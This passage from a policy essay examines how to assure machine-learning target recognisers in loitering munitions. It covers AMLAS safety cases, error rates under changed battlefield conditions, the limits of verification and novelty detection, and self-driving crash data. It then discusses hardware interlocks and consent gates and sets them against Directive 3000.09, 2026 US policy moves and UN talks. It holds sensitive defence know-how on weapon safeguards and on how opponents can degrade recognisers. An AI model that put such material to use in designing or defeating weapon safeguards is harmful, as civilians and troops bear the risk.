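
In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge engineers to aim for safe use of AI rather than safe AI. They argue that testing is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. Yet they call work to improve the model itself "welcome and necessary", so their objection is to relying on it alone.

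### A safety case for the recogniser

The best-known method on the trustworthiness side comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. For the munition's recogniser, the six stages might look like this:

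1. **Scope.** Safety engineers identify the accidents that the recogniser could contribute to, such as an attack on an ambulance.
2. **Requirements.** They turn each danger into something measurable, for example "label fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 as a military vehicle, from any angle and in any light".
3. **Data.** Developers collect images that match the munition's camera and cover the expected conditions, with correct labels and enough ambulances.
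4. **Learning.** They train the network and record why they chose that model.
5. **Verification.** They test it on images kept separate from those used in development.
6. **Deployment.** They test it again inside the munition, with the real camera and computer.

The data stage catches problems that an overall accuracy figure can hide. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that performed impressively even though 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also point out that some errors matter more than others. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than one that reads it as 70. Likewise, a recogniser that mistakes a truck for an ambulance wastes an attack, while the opposite mistake can kill patients.

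Most worked examples come from driving. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists other uses of such methods in self-driving software. AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error, as a munition's steering software might.

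The US military has a similar proposal, though it is not official policy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, would require each programme to argue that its system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope", and to keep checking this after the system enters service. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a system can pass several separate reviews and still have a danger that none of them caught. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a misleading image could make it move dangerously. Similarly, a fuze board could certify a munition's arming locks while nobody assessed its recogniser.

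Developers must state their assumptions in a safety case, but its conclusion can be no stronger than its evidence. A developer could complete all 34 items for a recogniser that still makes too many mistakes.

### When the battlefield differs from the test set

One kind of evidence is an estimate of how often the network will be wrong in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, whose team included two researchers from Britain's defence laboratory, divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimate the share of real inputs that will fall in it, $w_i$, and the chance that the network misclassifies such an input, $e_i$. The overall chance of a misclassification is then

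$$P = \sum_i w_i e_i.$$

The shares $w_i$ make up the operational profile, and the network's reliability changes when they change. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers and only three cells.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of objects in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Dusk or haze | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Smoke or netting | 20% | 5% | 40% |
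| **Overall error rate** | | **2.0%** | **9.4%** |

The network's error rate has risen almost fivefold, even though nobody has altered it. An opponent can cause such an increase with smoke generators and nets. If wrong attack requests rose in the same proportion, the munition that makes nine wrong attacks inside its area in 1,000 sorties would make about 42.

The calculation also leaves out objects that fit none of the cells, such as a vehicle the developers had never seen. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot reliably notice the errors. A network's score is therefore least informative in unfamiliar conditions, which is where the operator most needs it.

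Developers can avoid guessing the profile by requiring a low error rate in every condition, but this takes a lot of testing. Five kinds of light, five of weather and four of camouflage already make 100 combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each combination would take about 300,000 independent test images in total, with no mistakes.

### What a proof or a warning signal can add

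The most thorough recent review of the evidence is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies. It describes the state of research at the end of 2024, so some of its figures may be out of date.

Formal verification can prove that altering an image by less than a certain amount will not change the network's answer. According to the National Academies, researchers compare verification methods on collections of small images, and verification is "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. Images in TinyImageNet, one of the larger collections, are 64 pixels square. A one-megapixel camera records about 240 times as many pixels.

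Even a successful proof establishes only that the network's answer is stable. If the network already labels an ambulance as a truck, a proof may show that it will keep doing so when a few pixels change. Fog and camouflage nets alter an image in ways that a limit on pixel changes does not describe well. Without a proof, developers can at least test the network by attacking it themselves. The National Academies reported that researchers had not achieved much more than 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark of such attacks.

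A novelty detector is meant to raise an alarm when an object is unlike anything in the training data. It compares the network's internal representation of the object with those of familiar objects. But networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires. A network trained to separate tanks from lorries may not have learned to detect a red cross. It could then represent an ambulance just as it represents a lorry, and the detector would raise no alarm.

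Another method, conformal prediction, replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. The developer tests the network on labelled images it was not trained on and finds a cut-off score that the correct label exceeds 99% of the time. In use, the system lists every label that scores above the cut-off. A munition could be designed to attack only if every label on the list was military, so a list containing "armoured truck" and "ambulance" would block the attack.

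The 99% is an average over all objects, and it holds only if they resemble the images used to set the cut-off. If one object in 200 is an ambulance, the system could leave "ambulance" off the list every time and still list the correct label for 99% of objects. Developers can set a separate cut-off for ambulances, but they need enough images of ambulances as they will look in that war.

Novelty detectors and prediction sets are still useful as extra vetoes, though not as proof that a target is lawful.

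### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The National Academies report that a leading image recogniser is 97.0% accurate, which is an error rate of 3%, whereas engineers commonly expect a safety-critical system to have an error rate of one in a billion. They call this gap, a factor of 30 million, "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The 97.0% figure may overstate how close the recogniser is to that goal. It comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. A munition acts on only one label, and EfficientNet's first guess was right about 84% of the time. Newer networks do better.

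On the other hand, one in a billion is a standard for flight controls and similar equipment. Whether one wrong attack in every 1,000 or 10,000 sorties is tolerable depends on the particular war and the alternatives. A commander might compare the recogniser with the crews and weapons it would replace.

The National Academies draw on both perspectives. They want engineers to add safeguards, such as radar that can work when cameras fail. They also conclude that developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy in all conditions of use, instead of giving up accuracy in rare cases to improve it in common ones.

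### Failures that appeared only on the road

Armed forces publish little about how their AI fails, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, turns to the crashes that American companies have to report. This paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss-backed foundation, sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

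| Cause | Share of crashes | Anticipated in design? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

83% of the crashes fell into groups that designers had not anticipated. In one crash, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier but sped up. After hitting the pedestrian, it lost track of her and dragged her about 20 feet while moving to the kerb.

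These percentages don't show how often self-driving cars crash, or whether they are more dangerous than human drivers. The largest group, the 50% attributed to false detections, is partly inferred from rear-end collisions. About 30% of crashes with human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so false detections may not explain all of the 50%. Cummings also rejects generative AI for weapons, partly because older models such as GPT-4 performed poorly, but newer models have weakened that part of the case.

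The finding about unanticipated failures matters more for weapons. If simulation and design reviews missed the main causes of crashes on public roads, they will probably miss some causes of failure in battle, where people are trying to deceive the software. Cummings therefore calls for physical test ranges rather than a ban. Developers could also fly the recogniser without a warhead during exercises and record what it would have attacked. Neither method would reproduce deceptions an opponent had not yet used, so a programme would have to repeat its tests as the war changed.

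### Which risks each approach can lower

Hawkins and colleagues note that a safeguard without machine learning may reduce how much assurance the learned component needs. For a munition, this reduction applies only to accidents the safeguard can stop.

| Accident | Fixed safeguard | What the recogniser still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in the launcher | Arming locks | Nothing |
| Attack outside the permitted area | Area gate | Very little |
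| Attack on a hospital | No-strike list | That it rarely picks out hospitals missing from the list |
| Attack on an ambulance inside the area | None that can identify it | That it rarely mistakes ambulances for targets |

Better recognition does almost nothing against the first accident, because reviewers already assume that the software sends a false firing signal. It would help with the last accident, where halving the recogniser's error rate would cut the munition's nine wrong attacks to about four or five and a second area gate would do almost nothing. The commander's limits on place, time and type of target can also lower the risk of a wrong attack, as can an operator with independent evidence.

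### Do interlocks excuse poor recognisers?

One objection to interlocks is that they make it easier to field a bad recogniser. A commander who hears that six gates protect the weapon may not ask how often it confuses buses with troop carriers. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off that includes the cost of mitigating errors elsewhere in the system, so a developer with good safeguards has a reason to spend less on data. Cummings reports that the US government has also greatly reduced its staff for testing AI, which leaves fewer people to object.

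The residual-risk floor $pf$ (the rate of wrong requests times the share that satisfy the gate's condition) shows how little slack a gate can justify. Suppose the developer uses a perfect gate as an excuse to replace a good recogniser, with an error rate of $p$, by a worse one with an error rate of $p'$. The weapon then makes more wrong attacks than the good recogniser would without any gate when

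$$p' > \frac{p}{f}.$$

If 90% of wrong requests come from inside the permitted area, a rise of just over 11% in the error rate cancels the benefit of the area gate.

Leaving out the gates would not solve this. Armies under pressure might field the same recogniser anyway, and their own crews would lose the protection of the arming locks. A better rule is to set the recogniser's accuracy requirement separately for each accident, and to give no credit for a gate that cannot block that accident. Independent assessors could then report the error rate inside the boundary separately. If a programme cannot measure that rate in realistic conditions, its munition should attack only targets that a person has picked out or that a fixed filter can identify.

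## Do present rules require such interlocks?

Fuze standards require arming locks, but their limits on accidental arming apply only until the munition is safely away from its crew. After that, a loitering munition falls under rules on autonomous weapons. The main American directive and the draft text from the UN talks call for limits on when and where such a weapon may attack, but neither requires a separate device to enforce them. A developer could comply with a timer that the learned software cannot alter, or with a few lines of code in the program that steers the munition.

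### What Directive 3000.09 requires

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It also covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The way a designer could meet the directive's requirements varies from one requirement to another.

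| Demand | Main way to meet it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or obtain further operator input | Fixed check | Whether the limits suit the target |
| Include appropriate safety and anti-tamper measures | Fixed checks and design analysis | Tampering that nobody foresaw |
| Let trained operators activate and deactivate functions | Fixed switch, tested with operators | What happens when the link fails |
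| Function as anticipated against adaptive opponents | Testing | Deceptions that no test included |
| Account for risks to non-targets | Human judgement, informed by tests | Changes after launch |
| Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human judgement | How much is appropriate |

The first requirement comes closest to an interlock. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot get further input, so it has to stop when its time runs out. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive mentioned only a timeframe here, and the 2023 version added the geographic area.

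The 2023 version also weakened the standard of proof. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that testing, training and procedures once had to "ensure" that weapons met these demands and now have to "provide sufficient confidence". The directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. Thirty test flights without a breach of the area limit would show, with 95% confidence, only that the limit would be breached on fewer than about one flight in ten. A separate, fully analysed gate would justify far more confidence, but a programme doesn't have to build one.

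The Pentagon could require gates without rewriting the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering already has to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, along with "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that isn't AI. An area gate isn't AI, so those requirements could include a separate processor and position sensor for it.

Two of the directive's testing rules are also easier to follow with separate gates. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data, and after any software change they must check that critical safety features still work. If the area limit and the recogniser share a program, every retraining could affect the limit. Under the directive, extra testing may also be necessary when a change affects how the system moves from one operating state to another. Six gates, each open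 or closed, have only 64 combinations, so an engineer can list them all and mark which changes between them the design allows, but nobody could make such a list for a neural network.

The directive does account for the downside of blocking attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and rules out interpreting this to mean that a weapon should never engage anything. That is reasonable, but the directive sets no number, so each programme has much more room to argue for its own acceptable level than the Walske criteria left.

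### How a consent gate affects senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and officials at the same level must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, the reviewers verify the time and area limits, the treatment of non-targets, the safety design and the test plans. Their review is a human judgement about the whole design, and could catch a recogniser that no other board has assessed.

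Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects, such as missiles and drones, and not at people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves.

The second exemption makes the attack-consent gate legally important. If hardware blocks every attack until an operator has approved that particular target, the developer has a good case that the loitering munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the munition can search on its own after losing its link, it does need senior review.

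This gives developers a welcome reason to install the gate, but it also exempts the weapon from the review, even though the weapon's safety then depends on how often operators refuse wrong recommendations. An operator who approves a misleading picture within seconds has still formally selected the target. Semi-autonomous weapons must still be tested, and a programme could use those tests to measure how many planted mistakes its operators accept.

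The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must report waivers to Congress's defence committees, giving the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

### More specific design rules

In 2007 the Pentagon published something closer to a list of interlocks, in a safety guide for unmanned systems. It advised designers to keep power away from weapons until as late in the sequence as practical, and to require two independent, valid messages in the right order before firing, each resulting from a separate action by an authorised person. A fixed check can enforce both rules. But the guide was only advice to programmes, and the later directive did not turn its list into requirements.

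Britain has separate rules for AI and for munitions. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers who is responsible for an AI system's risks and what evidence its developers need throughout its life. Munitions must also meet the ministry's rules for ordnance and explosives, which require a safety case. A NATO standard for fuzes, STANAG 4187, calls for independent safety features, much as MIL-STD-1316 does. A British loitering munition would have arming locks because of the ordnance rules, but confidence in the safety of its recogniser would depend mostly on testing and on the judgement of the people who accept the risk.

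### Changes in Washington during 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

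The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A recall link would meet that definition until someone jammed it. The memorandum also orders the armed forces to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on. This rules out an interlock whose key the manufacturer holds, but does not rule out a consent gate whose code the crew holds.

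Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was concerned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. Shorter testing is the more immediate worry for the recogniser, because the directive relies mainly on tests to protect against wrong targets.

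Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the draft would require of autonomous weapons:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
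- monitoring data for operators, and records of how the system selected its targets;
- the senior review, which would become law instead of Pentagon policy.

The fail-safe clause is the closest of these to a design rule, and a fixed check could implement it. The clause suits a ship's gun better than a munition, because manual control of a munition requires a working communications link. If that link is jammed, a useful fail-safe would stop the attack without human input.

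The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could give designers evidence they lack on common-cause failures, such as the earlier pin failure that South Africa had not heard about before the Lohatla accident. But the repository and the test rules both need staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds.

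The House committee's version would instead extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that proposes targets to staff. Such software has no fuze or firing circuit in which to put a gate. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to add safeguards to the bill.

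A planned Pentagon command could affect who carries out safety reviews. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' drone programmes, with a target date of 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are to discuss acquisition powers for the command with Congress by the end of December, but reports no change to safety review. The 2023 directive assigns safety design and testing mainly to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Other combatant commands have lighter duties, mostly about how they use the weapons. If the new command buys its own weapons, the directive should give it the heavier duties too.

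The other initiative concerns defences against drones. In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these defences as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that this corrected version also sends legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. It drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel, apparently because it removes every reference to that post. This does not necessarily abolish the fielding review.

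Recording delays is sensible because a base that waits for approval may be hit. But if officials record only the harm from waiting, every safeguard will look like a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 firing requests, a designer who counted only false inhibits would choose no vetoes and accept 100 shots at friendly aircraft.

### The UN rolling text

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. In the December 2025 draft, the measures closest to interlocks are all things states "should" do.

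Fixed checks can enforce the text's limits on duration, area and number of engagements, but they can enforce its limit on types of targets only for some radars. States should also make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate its effects, which takes testing and judgement.

One clause, which would fit an interlock almost exactly, calls on states to ensure that the weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A designer could meet this requirement by storing the limits in memory that the learned software cannot write to. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants at a January 2026 consultation objected to the word "significantly". Their objection was a good one, because if software may move a boundary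 by 50 metres on the grounds that this is insignificant, ten such changes could move it 500 metres. A write-protected limit avoids the problem because the software cannot change it at all.

Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition with only a recall link would therefore comply, although one jammer could leave no way to stop the munition. The text gives no failure rate for self-destruction, unlike the mine protocol.

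### What the experts agreed in September

On the day the experts adopted their final report, the chair explained that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

This differs from the American exemption, which depends partly on how developers intend the weapon to work. The founder of X-Drone described a drone whose software can attack with or without a person's involvement. If its makers intended it to wait for an operator, they might call it semi-autonomous under the American rules. Under the UN description, its ability to attack alone should be enough to include it. A consent gate in separate hardware would help under both, because a weapon that physically cannot fire without the operator's code cannot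 attack alone. A setting in a software menu would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

Under both definitions, a weapon launched with a tank filter is still autonomous if it chooses among the tanks itself. The chair explained that a formation chosen by the people planning an attack counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of objects from which the weapon chooses does not. The American directive likewise does not count "a particular model of tank" as a target that an operator has selected.

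Türkiye's statement the same day suggests that the wording on legal reviews of new weapons had changed from "should" to "must" since December. Türkiye accepted the "must" paragraphs only as restatements of each state's existing obligations. It also read the clause on mission parameters as permitting autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised. That reading is compatible with the gates, which let the learned software steer but not control the limits.

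### Two more years of talks

By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention under which the talks take place, which has 128 members and decides by consensus.

The members met in Geneva in November and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference's president told reporters that some had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the members left open whether the instrument will be binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and argued that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology.

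The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument that goes further than the experts' text by including the "by nature" restriction and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A fixed check could not fully enforce either.

Opponents say existing law is enough. Türkiye wants the experts' text to remain a framework that records where states agree, and does not want it to require anyone to share source code or training data. That last concern is a weak objection to interlocks, because an inspector could check that a timer cuts power to the fuze without seeing the recogniser's weights. A state could still change the hardware after the inspection, however.

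The argument that national rules are enough is strongest for arming locks. Armed forces adopted these without any treaty on autonomous weapons because they prevent accidents that kill their own crews. Limits on area and time mostly protect civilians in another country, and they can stop the attacker from striking legitimate targets. A state has less reason to accept such limits if its opponent does not, so a binding agreement could add most here.
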